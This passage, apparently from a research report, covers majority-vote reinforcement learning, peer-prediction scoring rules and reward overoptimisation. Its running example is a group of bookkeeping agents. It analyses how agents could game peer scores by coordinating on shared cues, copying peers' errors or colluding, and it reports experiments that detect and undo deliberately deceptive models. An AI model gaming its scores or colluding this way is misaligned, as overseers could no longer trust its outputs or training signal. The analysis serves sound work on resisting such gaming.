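4. The program computes each answer's *advantage*, which is how much better it scored than the rest of its group.
5. The training algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. The updated model then produces new answers for another vote.

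The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formula for the advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose 8 of the 32 answers match the most common result. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each matching answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each of the others gets about −0.6. Subtracting the mean removes the effect of the question's difficulty, which all 32 answers share, so this is relative performance evaluation inside training. If all 32 answers match, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the question.

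The "peers" in this method are answers sampled from a single model, so they differ only because sampling is random.

The gains were large. The table shows the percentage of single answers that were right before and after training. AIME, AMC and MATH-500 are sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
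|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The researchers tested each model on the same questions it had trained on, though it never saw the answers. This makes the scores higher than they would be on new questions, but it doesn't explain the whole gain. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on one set of questions, its scores on the other sets also improved. On MATH-500, its improvement was close to that of a copy trained on the same questions with the correct answers.

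Some of the improvement may have little to do with mathematics, because the untrained model probably failed many easy problems by rambling or not stating a clear final result. Zuo and colleagues trained a smaller model separately on each of the five difficulty levels in MATH-500. Before training, it got 26% of the easiest problems right, compared with 36% of the medium ones, and its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens. After training, it got 71% of the easiest problems right, and its answers averaged 624 tokens. The gain on the hardest problems was much smaller, from 22% to 39%. Zuo and colleagues conclude that the method fails when a model knows too little about a subject to begin with.

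They also explain why the method works even when the vote is often wrong. Early in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training on AIME, the most common answer was right on only 37% of questions, yet 92% of individual rewards matched those the true answer would have given. The model's wrong answers varied so much that most didn't match the most common answer even when it was wrong, so they correctly earned 0. But the model got only about 13% of AIME answers right before training, so giving every answer a 0 would have been about 87% accurate, not far below the 92%, while teaching it nothing.

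A vote can also reinforce an error. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the most common answer may reflect a systematic bias, and *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows a popular wrong answer gaining votes as training rewards it. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that some training runs collapse.

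### How wrong votes cancel out

It is surprising that the method works so well, because voting on a single question only shows the model's most common answer and adds no information about whether that answer is right. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that it is a mistake to consider each question separately, because training combines the results from a whole batch of questions into a single change to the weights, which all questions share.

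Each question in the batch contributes a *gradient*, a direction in which to move the weights. In batches of 64 or more, on three of the models that Wilson and colleagues studied, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it, and the other questions accounted for the rest. In one model's first batch, the majority was wrong on 76 questions that had a mix of right and wrong answers, but the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

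A wrong vote therefore does little harm by itself. It matters if many wrong votes push the weights in the same direction. To measure this, Wilson and colleagues compare the update from majority votes, $G_{\text{mv}}$, with the update that the true answers would have produced, $G_{\text{gold}}$:

$$G_{\text{mv}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{gold}} + E_\perp.$$

$\beta$ is *shrinkage*, the part of the correct update that is missing from the update based on votes. Shrinkage slows learning without changing its direction, much like a lower learning rate. The remainder, $E_\perp$, is *misdirection*, which pushes the weights at right angles to the correct update. Its relative size is $R_\perp = \|E_\perp\|/\|G_{\text{gold}}\|$.

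Misdirection tends to cancel out because of how vectors add. If 100 arrows of equal length all point the same way, their sum is 100 times as long as one arrow. If they point in random directions, the sum is typically only about 10 times as long. Gradients from true answers have a small component in common, so their sum grows almost in proportion to the batch once the batch is large. Errors with nothing in common grow only with its square root. For a batch of $B$ questions, a fraction $\varepsilon$ of which have a wrong majority, the exact relation is

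$$R_\perp^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}.$$

Here $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical sizes of the error gradients and the true gradients, while $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ measure how closely the gradients of each kind align with one another. Suppose 40% of votes are wrong, the two kinds of gradient are equally large, and $\rho_g$ is 0.02, close to what Wilson and colleagues measured. If the error gradients don't align with one another at all, a batch of 256 questions gives $R_\perp \approx 0.26$. Without shrinkage, this turns the update about 14 degrees from the correct direction. Ten times as many questions would cut this to 5 degrees. But if the error gradients align with one another as closely as the true gradients do, the update is off by about 24 degrees, and even unlimited questions would only reduce that to 22.

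To find out which case applies, Wilson and colleagues computed gradients for five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They scored the same answers to mathematics problems by majority vote and by the true result, then compared the gradients' directions using the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Two gradients based on true results but computed from different questions had a cosine between 0.37 and 0.84, depending on the model. Using majority votes instead for one of the two gradients changed the cosine by less than 0.04 on every model.

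After correcting for the noise from the limited number of questions, Wilson and colleagues estimated cosines between 0.997 and 1.013. The true value can't exceed 1, so the estimates are consistent with no systematic difference in direction. For the two Llama models, however, the margins of error allow a difference of 20 degrees or more.

### Frequent errors and shared errors

In another test, Wilson and colleagues corrupted correct rewards for one of the Qwen models. In one version they reversed rewards at random. In the other they reversed about the same number by a shared rule, marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect answers right. The table shows the corrected cosine with the true update.

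| Share of rewards reversed | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random reversals didn't change the update's direction even at a 30% reversal rate, although the estimate at that rate was too noisy for a confidence interval. If each reward $r$ flips with probability $\varepsilon$, its expected value becomes $(1-2\varepsilon)r + \varepsilon$. Subtracting the group's average removes the constant, so the expected update is $(1-2\varepsilon)$ times the correct one. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, it points the same way but is only 40% as long.

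The length rule trained the model to prefer short answers on every question. With 20% of rewards wrong, the update was 73 degrees off the correct direction, and with 30% wrong it was slightly more than 90 degrees off. Whether the same kind of error recurs across questions therefore matters more than how often rewards are wrong.

On the same answers, 7.5% of the rewards from majority votes were wrong, but the errors were mostly specific to each question, and the corrected cosine was 0.997. An off-the-shelf reward model had a slightly lower cosine of 0.982, with a confidence interval that excluded 1. A larger batch wouldn't remove this small deviation because the reward model has general preferences that apply to every question. The same reasoning suggests that an owner who always prefers confident summaries could do more lasting damage than one who makes many unrelated mistakes.

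### Training on true answers still ends ahead

A nearly correct direction at each step doesn't guarantee the same final model. Wilson and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same questions in the same order, one with majority votes and the other with true answers. After 20 steps they tested both on MATH-500, which had almost no overlap with the training questions.

| | Gain in single-answer accuracy | Accuracy of a 64-answer vote |
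|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 74.7% |
| Majority votes | 23.7 points | 77.2% |
| True answers | 26.2 points | 84.5% |

Training on majority votes achieved about 90% of the gain in single-answer accuracy that training on true answers did, but only about a quarter of the gain in majority-vote accuracy. It mostly made the model more consistently give the answers it already favoured, whereas training on true answers more often changed which answer it favoured.

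Training on votes did correct some of the model's most common answers, though. Of the 66 hardest test problems that the untrained model's vote got wrong, 13 had a correct majority after training, nearly three times as many as random variation would produce. The model hadn't trained on those problems, so it must have learned something useful from other problems.

Doubling the batch didn't close the gap between the two copies, as one would expect if misdirection within each batch were already small. The gap may be partly due to errors building up over time. Wilson and colleagues found that over nine steps, the errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The copy trained on votes also increasingly agreed with wrong majorities. The share of its answers that matched the vote exceeded the share that were right by 9 percentage points at the start and 15 by the end, while this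 difference barely changed for the other copy.

These training runs were short and used one model from the Qwen family, whose members can improve even from rewards unrelated to correctness. Wilson and colleagues collected results from two other groups that trained models on majority votes and tested them on separate questions. Those results varied more widely, with majority-vote training recovering between 55% and 100% of the gain from training on true answers.

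### When the peers are separate agents

All of these training results come from taking a vote among a single model's own answers. Separate agents differ in ways that could make peer agreement work better or worse.

A vote among different models can draw on knowledge that one model lacks. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question 40% of the time. The majority answer across 64 samples is right only about 5% of the time, because more samples make the model's most common answer, here the wrong one, more likely to win. Other models might give the right answer and outvote it. They might also share its mistake, particularly if they were trained on similar data. Yang and colleagues warn that rewards become more vulnerable to correlated errors as they rely less on independent evidence.

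Votes from other agents may also be less useful for training than an agent's own votes, even when they are about as accurate. Wilson and colleagues took the answers their model gave after 20 steps of training and scored them using votes from the original, untrained version. Those votes were right on 33% of questions, compared with 35% for the current model's own votes. Yet they produced only 63% of the correct update, while the current model's votes produced 98%. The original version is in effect a different agent whose most common answers no longer match those of the model in training. Wilson and colleagues did not test votes from unrelated models, but accuracy alone may not determine how useful those votes are for training.

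Separate agents can also have separate interests. In majority-vote training, all the samples update the same weights, so no sample can get ahead of another. When each agent has its own score, an agent that knows the right answer but expects the others to be wrong scores higher by copying their mistake. Peer prediction, which rewards agents for reports that help predict what others report, is meant to remove this incentive.

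The four bookkeepers that book equipment as office supplies share the harmful kind of error. Their error rate is lower than the rate of random reversals that did no harm in Wilson and colleagues' test. But their mistakes would all push an agent's weights in much the same direction, and training it on more ledgers would only add more laptops with the same wrong label.

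## The case for rewarding reports that help predict peers' answers

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024), a review of more than 25 scoring rules, uses a photograph of an Iberian lynx to show the problem with paying for agreement. If other people will probably recognise the animal only as a lynx, someone labelling the photograph earns more by answering "lynx" than "Iberian lynx".

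Peer prediction rules still compare an agent's report with its peers' reports, but they reward it for how much it helps predict them. A report can be informative without matching, as when "Iberian lynx" is strong evidence that the next person will write "lynx".

### Scoring a report as a prediction

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed the rule that gave peer prediction its name. Each rater reports an experience with a product. The platform works out what that report implies about another rater's report, and then scores the implied prediction:

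$$\text{score} = \ln P(\text{peer's report} \mid \text{my report}).$$

The logarithm is one of several *proper scoring rules*, which give forecasters their highest expected score for stating the probabilities they believe.

In Miller and colleagues' example, a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality. A buyer has a good experience 85% of the time with a high-quality product and 45% of the time with a low-quality one. After a bad experience, a buyer should still expect the next buyer to have a good one with 54% probability, so if the platform paid for agreement, the unhappy buyer would report a good experience. Under the log rule, an honest bad report has an expected score of −0.69 and a false good report −0.75. The false report scores worse because the platform would infer from it a 71% chance of another good report, when the buyer believes the chance is 54%.

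The platform does these calculations, so buyers don't have to. It needs to know how common high quality is and how buyers' experiences depend on quality, and the buyers must share those beliefs. Different experiences must also lead to different predictions about what other buyers will report, a condition called *stochastic relevance*. Even then, honesty is guaranteed to be a buyer's best strategy only if the other buyers are honest. If every buyer always reports a good experience, each scores $\ln 0.71$, or −0.34, which is higher than the −0.63 that honest buyers average.

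People do find such strategies. Gao, Mao, Chen and Adams (2014) had online workers play a simple version of the game repeatedly, with the possible earnings displayed. According to Lehmann, the workers soon coordinated on untruthful reports that paid more, and they were less honest than workers on a fixed fee. The comparison was unusually favourable to the fixed fee because the game made coordination easy and honesty took no effort. But an agent that trains on millions of scored answers also has many chances to learn which strategies score well.

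### The Bayesian Truth Serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, found a way to do without the platform's knowledge of what people believe. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of respondents will give each answer. An answer then scores well if it is more common than the group predicted:

$$\text{score of answer } k = \ln \frac{\text{actual share giving } k}{\text{geometric mean of the predicted shares for } k}.$$

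The respondent also earns points for accurate predictions.

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) uses a survey about exaggerating tax deductions to explain why this favours honesty. People who exaggerate tend to think the habit is more common than other people do. They therefore expect "yes" to be surprisingly common, meaning more common than the group predicts on average. People who don't exaggerate expect the same of "no". Both groups expect to do best by telling the truth, even if they think they are in the minority.

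Suppose 100 bookkeeping agents classify a laptop. Thirty spread its cost over several years and predict that 40% of the agents will do so. The other seventy call it office supplies and predict that only 10% will spread the cost. Spreading the cost scores +0.68 and office supplies scores −0.13, although a majority vote would choose office supplies. The informed minority scores higher because the majority underestimated how many agents would disagree. But with the same numbers, the scoring rule would also reward thirty agents that shared an unusual mistake the other seventy had not foreseen.

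The proof that honesty is the best strategy assumes that respondents start from the same beliefs and update them by Bayes' rule, and that the sample is large enough for no single response to matter. Weaver and Prelec doubt that real surveys meet these conditions, and note that the game has other equilibria besides honesty. In their first experiment on the method, 133 people marked which of 72 names and terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented. People in the truth-serum group claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items, even when the researchers also paid ten cents for every item they claimed to recognise.

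Lehmann rightly objects that in most experiments of this kind, researchers told participants that honest answers would earn more but didn't explain the scoring, so the results mainly show that people believe such a promise. Another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments avoids this problem because participants saw their scores without any explanation. They still claimed to recognize fewer invented items as the survey went on. This result is more relevant to AI agents because training changes an agent through its scores, not through promises about them.

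### Using many tasks

Asking for predictions is cumbersome, and a platform with many similar tasks can estimate what it needs from the answers. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, build on a rule that Dasgupta and Ghosh published in 2013 for yes-or-no questions. An agent earns 1 if it agrees with a peer on a task they both did. It loses 1 if its answer to a second task matches the peer's answer to a third. The agents don't know which tasks the platform will use for which purpose. The expected payment is

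$$P(\text{match on the same task}) - P(\text{match on different tasks}).$$

If yes and no are equally common and honest agents agree 80% of the time, they earn $0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$. Agents that always say yes match on every task, so the bonus and the penalty cancel and they earn nothing.

Exact matching can punish honesty when there are more than two possible answers. Two graders who both like an essay may give it a 4 and a 5, and Shnayder and colleagues found that grades on a large online-course platform didn't meet the condition the simple rule needs. Their *Correlated Agreement* rule counts two answers as agreeing if they occur together more often than chance:

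$$\Delta_{ij} = P(i,j) - P(i)P(j), \qquad S(i,j) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \Delta_{ij} > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The payment is $S$ for the two agents' answers to the shared task, minus $S$ for their answers to two different tasks. Under the rule's assumptions, no combination of strategies pays more than honesty, and answering without looking at the task pays strictly less. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) explains that the platform has to know whether each pair of answers is positively or negatively correlated. It can estimate this if it has enough reports.

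A more recent rule, from *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019), makes honesty the best strategy whatever the other agents do. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) uses this approach to reward language models. The platform makes a table of how often each pair of answers occurs and computes its determinant, which for a yes-or-no question is

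$$P(\text{yes, yes})\,P(\text{no, no}) - P(\text{yes, no})\,P(\text{no, yes}).$$

In the example above, honest agents get $0.4 \times 0.4 - 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.15$ and constant answers again get 0.

All these rules treat the tasks as statistically alike and assume that an agent uses the same strategy on each. Schoenebeck and Yu (2023), in *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question*, describe a reviewer who likes a paper on an unpopular topic. The reviewer knows that other reviewers probably won't like it, but a rule trained on papers from every topic will predict that they will, so honesty may no longer be the reviewer's best strategy.

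A yes-or-no report also leaves out how confident an agent is. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) finds that rules that are truthful for two clear-cut observations generally fail when agents hold finer-grained beliefs, because agents near the dividing line may gain by misreporting. This could happen with the fifth bookkeeper's 20 borderline expenses.

Shnayder and colleagues assume that an agent's benefit rises in proportion to its payment, but this can fail when scores determine reputation. If the top-ranked agent on a platform gets most of the jobs, an agent may prefer a riskier strategy with a lower average score but a better chance of ranking first. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) looks for scoring rules under which honesty remains the best strategy for a wider range of rewards, and finds that this requires fairly simple scores.

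### Information instead of agreement

The rules have more in common than their formulas suggest. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, show that one can understand Miller and colleagues' rule, the Bayesian Truth Serum and Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule as paying for information about a peer's report. The idea is clearest in a log score with a baseline:

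$$\text{score} = \ln P(\text{peer's answer} \mid \text{my answer}) - \ln P(\text{peer's answer}).$$

The first term is Miller and colleagues' score. The second subtracts what a predictor could have achieved without seeing the agent's answer. Suppose again that yes and no are equally common and that honest answers match 80% of the time. A match earns $\ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47$ and a mismatch $\ln(0.2/0.5) = -0.92$, so the expected score is

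$$0.8 \times 0.47 - 0.2 \times 0.92 \approx 0.19.$$

A constant answer earns 0 because it doesn't help predict anything, so the two terms are equal. This holds only if the predictor adapts to how the agents behave. If its predictions were still based on honest reports while every agent said yes, each agent would earn 0.47.

When the probabilities are accurate, the average score is the *mutual information* between the two answers, a standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. By a theorem called the data-processing inequality, altering an answer without consulting anything else can't increase the information it carries about a peer's answer. An agent therefore can't gain by distorting what it knows or discarding part of it. However, if all the agents swap yes and no, their answers remain just as informative and get the same average score. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that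 no rule can score honest answers higher than answers relabelled in this way unless the platform knows something about the answers in advance.

The fifth bookkeeping agent, which came last under majority agreement, scores as well as the others when agents are rewarded for helping to predict their peers' answers. Suppose that 60 of the 100 expenses are travel, 20 are office supplies and 20 are equipment. The fifth agent uses all three categories, while the others put both supplies and equipment under supplies. Given enough earlier ledgers, a predictor can infer that when the fifth agent writes "equipment", the others will write "supplies". The fifth agent's answers then predict theirs perfectly, and all five agents average 0.67 per expense.

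A tie is an improvement, but it gives the fifth agent no reward for being right. Its distinction between supplies and equipment doesn't help predict what the other four will write, so stochastic relevance fails. If looking up the tax rule takes effort, the agent does better to skip it. Miller and colleagues suggest multiplying the scores to make effort worthwhile, but that doesn't help here because the extra score is zero.

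The result improves once just one other agent learns the rule. The two correct agents then average 0.74 while the other three still average 0.67, because only the correct agents can predict each other's use of "equipment". Majority agreement would still penalise the two correct agents. Under peer prediction, two agents that know something can earn more than three that don't, which may be the strongest argument for using it instead of voting. But this advantage depends on the predictor recognising how each agent's answers relate to the others', and on the two agents having learned a fact about accounting rather than some other pattern.

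### A cue that everyone can see

Suppose the question is whether an expense is deductible, and every agent answers yes if the invoice number is even and no if it is odd. These answers have nothing to do with deductibility, but they always match and are split evenly between yes and no across tasks. Once the predictor adapts, each agent therefore receives a reward of $\ln(1/0.5) = 0.69$, more than three times the reward for honest answers. Even if the predictor still assumed an 80% match, each agent would receive 0.47.

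The other rules have the same weakness. The table uses the same 80% match rate for honest reports. The rows have different scales, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Rule | Honest reports | Constant answer | Shared cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bonus minus penalty | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Determinant | 0.15 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Log score with baseline | 0.19 | 0 | 0.69 |

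The theorems about honesty assume that each agent has one private answer per task and that its report depends only on that answer. The data-processing inequality applies only to changes an agent makes to its own answer. The theorems don't cover this case because an invoice number is a second source of information, and it can be more predictable than the agent's answer.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that this problem affects every rule that uses only the agents' reports and works without advance knowledge of how those reports are distributed. For any such rule, there is a situation in which honesty isn't the best outcome for all the agents. If honest work also takes effort and using the cue doesn't, there is a situation in which every agent is better off using the cue. The proof relies on the fact that the reports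 alone don't show which of two patterns comes from honest work and which from the cue, so a rule that rewards one pattern more may be rewarding the cue. Gao and colleagues therefore prefer to compare some of the reports with trusted ones.

An agent that uses the invoice number as its cue while its peers are honest earns 0, so no agent gains by switching alone. Separate agents with no contact might therefore never coordinate on a cue. But a single operator running several agents could coordinate them, just as it could under majority voting. If the peers are samples from a single model, training changes them all together, so the fact that no agent gains by switching alone offers little protection.

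Written answers make coordination easier still, because an agent can use a cue without giving up the right answer. It can classify the invoice correctly and still choose its wording according to the invoice number. The cue has to vary from task to task in a way that the peers share, because the predictor could predict a fixed style just as well without the agent's report.

### Peer prediction with language models

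Most older rules need short answers, such as a grade or a choice from a list. Language models can assign a probability to any text, so the same idea can work on whole paragraphs. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, use a model to score written reviews by how well they predict other reviews. They prove that honest effort is approximately an equilibrium if the model's predictions are accurate enough.

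The most direct test on AI systems is by Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. They adapt a design by Schoenebeck and Yu with three roles. The *source* is the agent whose answer the system is scoring, the *target* is a peer who answered the same question, and the *expert* is a model that predicts the target's answer. For each question:

1. The expert sees three earlier questions with the target's answers, then the new question, and the system computes how probable the expert finds the target's actual answer.
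2. The system repeats this with the source's answers included, both to the earlier questions and to the new one.
3. The source's score is the increase in the log-probability of the target's answer.
4. The agents take turns as source and target, and the system combines the results over all pairs and all experts.

This is the log score with a baseline, except that the expert's estimates replace known probabilities. The expert never judges whether an answer is correct, so in principle it can be much weaker than the agents.

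Qiu and colleagues prove two theorems. The first applies when all agents and experts share the same beliefs about how answers are related. Honesty is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher expected payoff. The proof assumes that every report is a function of one private answer, which fails when agents can also base their reports on a shared cue. The second theorem allows beliefs to differ within a limit, provided they come from the same population. With enough agents and experts, no agent can then expect to gain more than a small amount by being the only one to lie. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that neither theorem covers agents that lie together.

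#### Restoring a deceptive model

In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then tried to restore its accuracy without using correct answers. Four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions from a collection of about 37,000 on subjects from mathematics to law. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, which has 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many. The researchers then trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

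This recovered most of the lost accuracy. Even with such a small expert, it also worked better than asking a model to grade the answers directly, including when the grader had 7 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues take this as evidence that the method withstands optimisation.

It is a limited test of that, though. Three of the four copies were answering honestly, so the score had to pick out honest answers that were already in the majority. The training also used a fixed set of answers, so the model could not try new ones, see how they scored and discover a cue, as it could in ordinary reinforcement learning.

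#### Weak experts and strong agents

Qiu and colleagues also tested how well the score separates honest agents from deceptive ones, using copies of the same model given either honest or deceptive instructions. The agents had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the experts had between 135 million and 7 billion.

Direct grading did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the size of the grader. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened, and worked well when the agents were over 100 times the size of the expert. Using larger groups of agents or combining several experts also helped.

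The proposed explanation is that a capable expert can work out much of the target's answer alone, so the source's answer makes little difference. A weak expert has to rely on the source, so an honest answer makes its prediction much better and a misleading one makes it much worse. This widens the gap between the scores for honest and misleading answers.

The pattern isn't entirely regular, so an expert's size is evidently not the only thing that matters. In pairwise tests, a 0.36B expert gave the honest copy of a 7B Qwen model the higher score on 79% of questions, and a 0.5B expert did so on 80%. A 3B expert did so on only 44%, which is worse than chance, but a 7B expert did so on 74%.

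The method might only detect which answers resemble the majority. To check this, Qiu and colleagues used agents from different model families and, in some tests, equal numbers of honest and deceptive agents. Small experts still did better than large ones. The same result held for a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary RLHF, without instructions to deceive, which makes it less likely that the method only detects artificial lies.

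#### When half the agents deceive

One of their own experiments justified the worry about majorities. Four copies of Llama-3.1-8B answered the questions, with a 7B Mistral model as the expert. When two or three copies were deceptive, they scored higher than the honest ones, so training on the scores would have rewarded deception. A single deceptive copy scored lower than the honest ones.

A smaller expert, a 0.36B model, did better. Honest copies still scored higher than deceptive ones when two of the four were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. Qiu and colleagues also calculated how a single copy's score would change if it switched between honesty and deception while the others stayed the same. With the small expert, honesty scored higher on average in every mix, including the one with three deceivers.

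They present this as a counterexample to the idea that a deceptive majority always wins, and describe reliable protection against collusion as an open problem. The result is encouraging, but the deceptive copies weren't really colluding. All were instructed to write a convincing false answer, but none was trying to make its answer predictable from the others'. A group that agreed on which falsehood to tell, or on a cue, would be harder to beat.

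#### Honest answers and correct answers

An agent can be honest but wrong, so Qiu and colleagues also measured how strongly the scores correlated with whether individual answers were correct. The agents in this test were ordinary models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of expert or grader | 0.135B | 0.36B | 0.5B | 1B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
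| Direct grading | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction outperformed direct grading with the three smallest models but did worse with the three largest. With a 7B expert, correct answers tended to score lower than incorrect ones.

Qiu and colleagues call the low correlations a "statistical artifact". A correlation between a continuous score and a yes-or-no outcome falls short of 1 even if the score separates right from wrong perfectly, and they point out that a 7B grader reaches only 0.24. This effect is real but explains less than they suggest. With bell-curve scores and equal numbers of right and wrong answers, perfect separation would still give a correlation of about 0.8. More importantly, the effect can only shrink a positive correlation, not make it negative.

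Their explanation of why weak experts do well is a better defence. They would expect the method to struggle here, because a 7B expert was about as capable as the best of these agents and more capable than the rest. But their explanation predicts nearly useless scores, whereas these scores favoured worse answers. One possible reason is that an expert can do well by recognising common mistakes. If most of the smaller models get a question wrong in the same way, another wrong answer may help the expert predict theirs more than the right answer does.

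Their other reply is that the score tracks accuracy better when averaged over whole subjects. The correlation between a model's average score in a subject and its accuracy there was 0.50. This helps someone choosing between models. It is less reassuring for training, which rewards individual answers, because averages can track accuracy even if the score often misranks two answers to the same question.

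The correlation also varied widely by subject, from about 0.8 in mathematics and biology and 0.75 in physics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues note that the method works better for reasoning than for recalling facts. They suggest that models may share more assumptions in scientific subjects, in which case their second theorem would require fewer agents, but they leave this for future research. Much of a bookkeeping agent's work requires knowing rules and conventions, so the physics results may not indicate how well the method would work for bookkeeping.

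Computing time is a smaller obstacle than the choice of expert. Scoring two 8B models on the full question set took 20 to 80 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 10 to 30 for directly grading one. The wrong expert can reverse the ranking, so Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several candidates on a small set of tasks with known answers and keeping the one that performs best. A developer who follows this advice needs some checked results before relying on the scores alone.

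## The case for tying every score to checked results

A fourth view is that checking should never stop, because a few checked results at the start are not enough. Its supporters accept that ratings and peer agreement are useful hints about quality. But they expect that once agents gain from raising a score, it will stay reliable only if part of it depends on *ground truth*, meaning the correct answer or real result, established independently of ratings and peers.

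A *spot check* compares a sample of outputs with ground truth, so nobody has to check everything. For example, a senior accountant might check ten of the 100 expenses at random. If an agent booked 20 of the 100 wrongly, the accountant has a 90% chance of finding at least one mistake, even if every other agent made the same mistakes.

### The overoptimisation law

The classic evidence comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, in which three OpenAI researchers measured how true quality changes as a model is optimised for a learned reward. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at the scale needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and defined its scores as true quality. They used this "gold" model to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They then trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels, optimised GPT-3 models against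 a proxy, and tracked the gold score.

They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n* selection, the model writes $n$ answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other method was reinforcement learning. For both, they measured distance from the starting model as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the divergence that RLHF penalises. The gain in gold score followed two formulas:

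$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the proxy's flaws later reduce it. The team fitted both separately for each method.

For best-of-n with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, true quality peaks at distance 5, with a gain of 2.5, and is back at its starting level at distance 10. An agent at distance 8 is only as good as one at distance 2. The proxy score rises throughout, so a developer who sees only that score can't tell where true quality peaked.

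These coefficients are only for illustration. Best-of-n selection would need about 200 billion answers per question to reach distance 5, while the largest test used 60,000 and reached about 3.2. The team chose the formula using at most 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting model. In its formula, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the peak is at distance 2.7 and the return to the starting level is at 7.4.

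Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the damage, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Fresh feedback should help too. If the developer covers the same distance in $k$ rounds and trains a new proxy for each, the formula predicts an extra gain of $\beta d \ln k$. In the reinforcement learning example, four rounds would raise the gain at distance 2.7 from 1.4 to 3.2. This prediction supports Cursor's practice of updating Composer every few hours, but it assumes that the coefficients stay the same across rounds, which the team didn't test.

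But fresh ratings only realign the proxy with the raters. The experiment treated the rater as right by definition. The team names this as the main limitation, since real people sometimes choose answers that only appear to be what they want. An owner who prefers confident summaries will teach that preference again in every round of ratings.

### What later experiments found

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the scaling law for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, when quality is measured by GPT-4's verdicts.

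Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a developer should optimise with a given amount of rating data. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the divergence the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\, K\}}.$$

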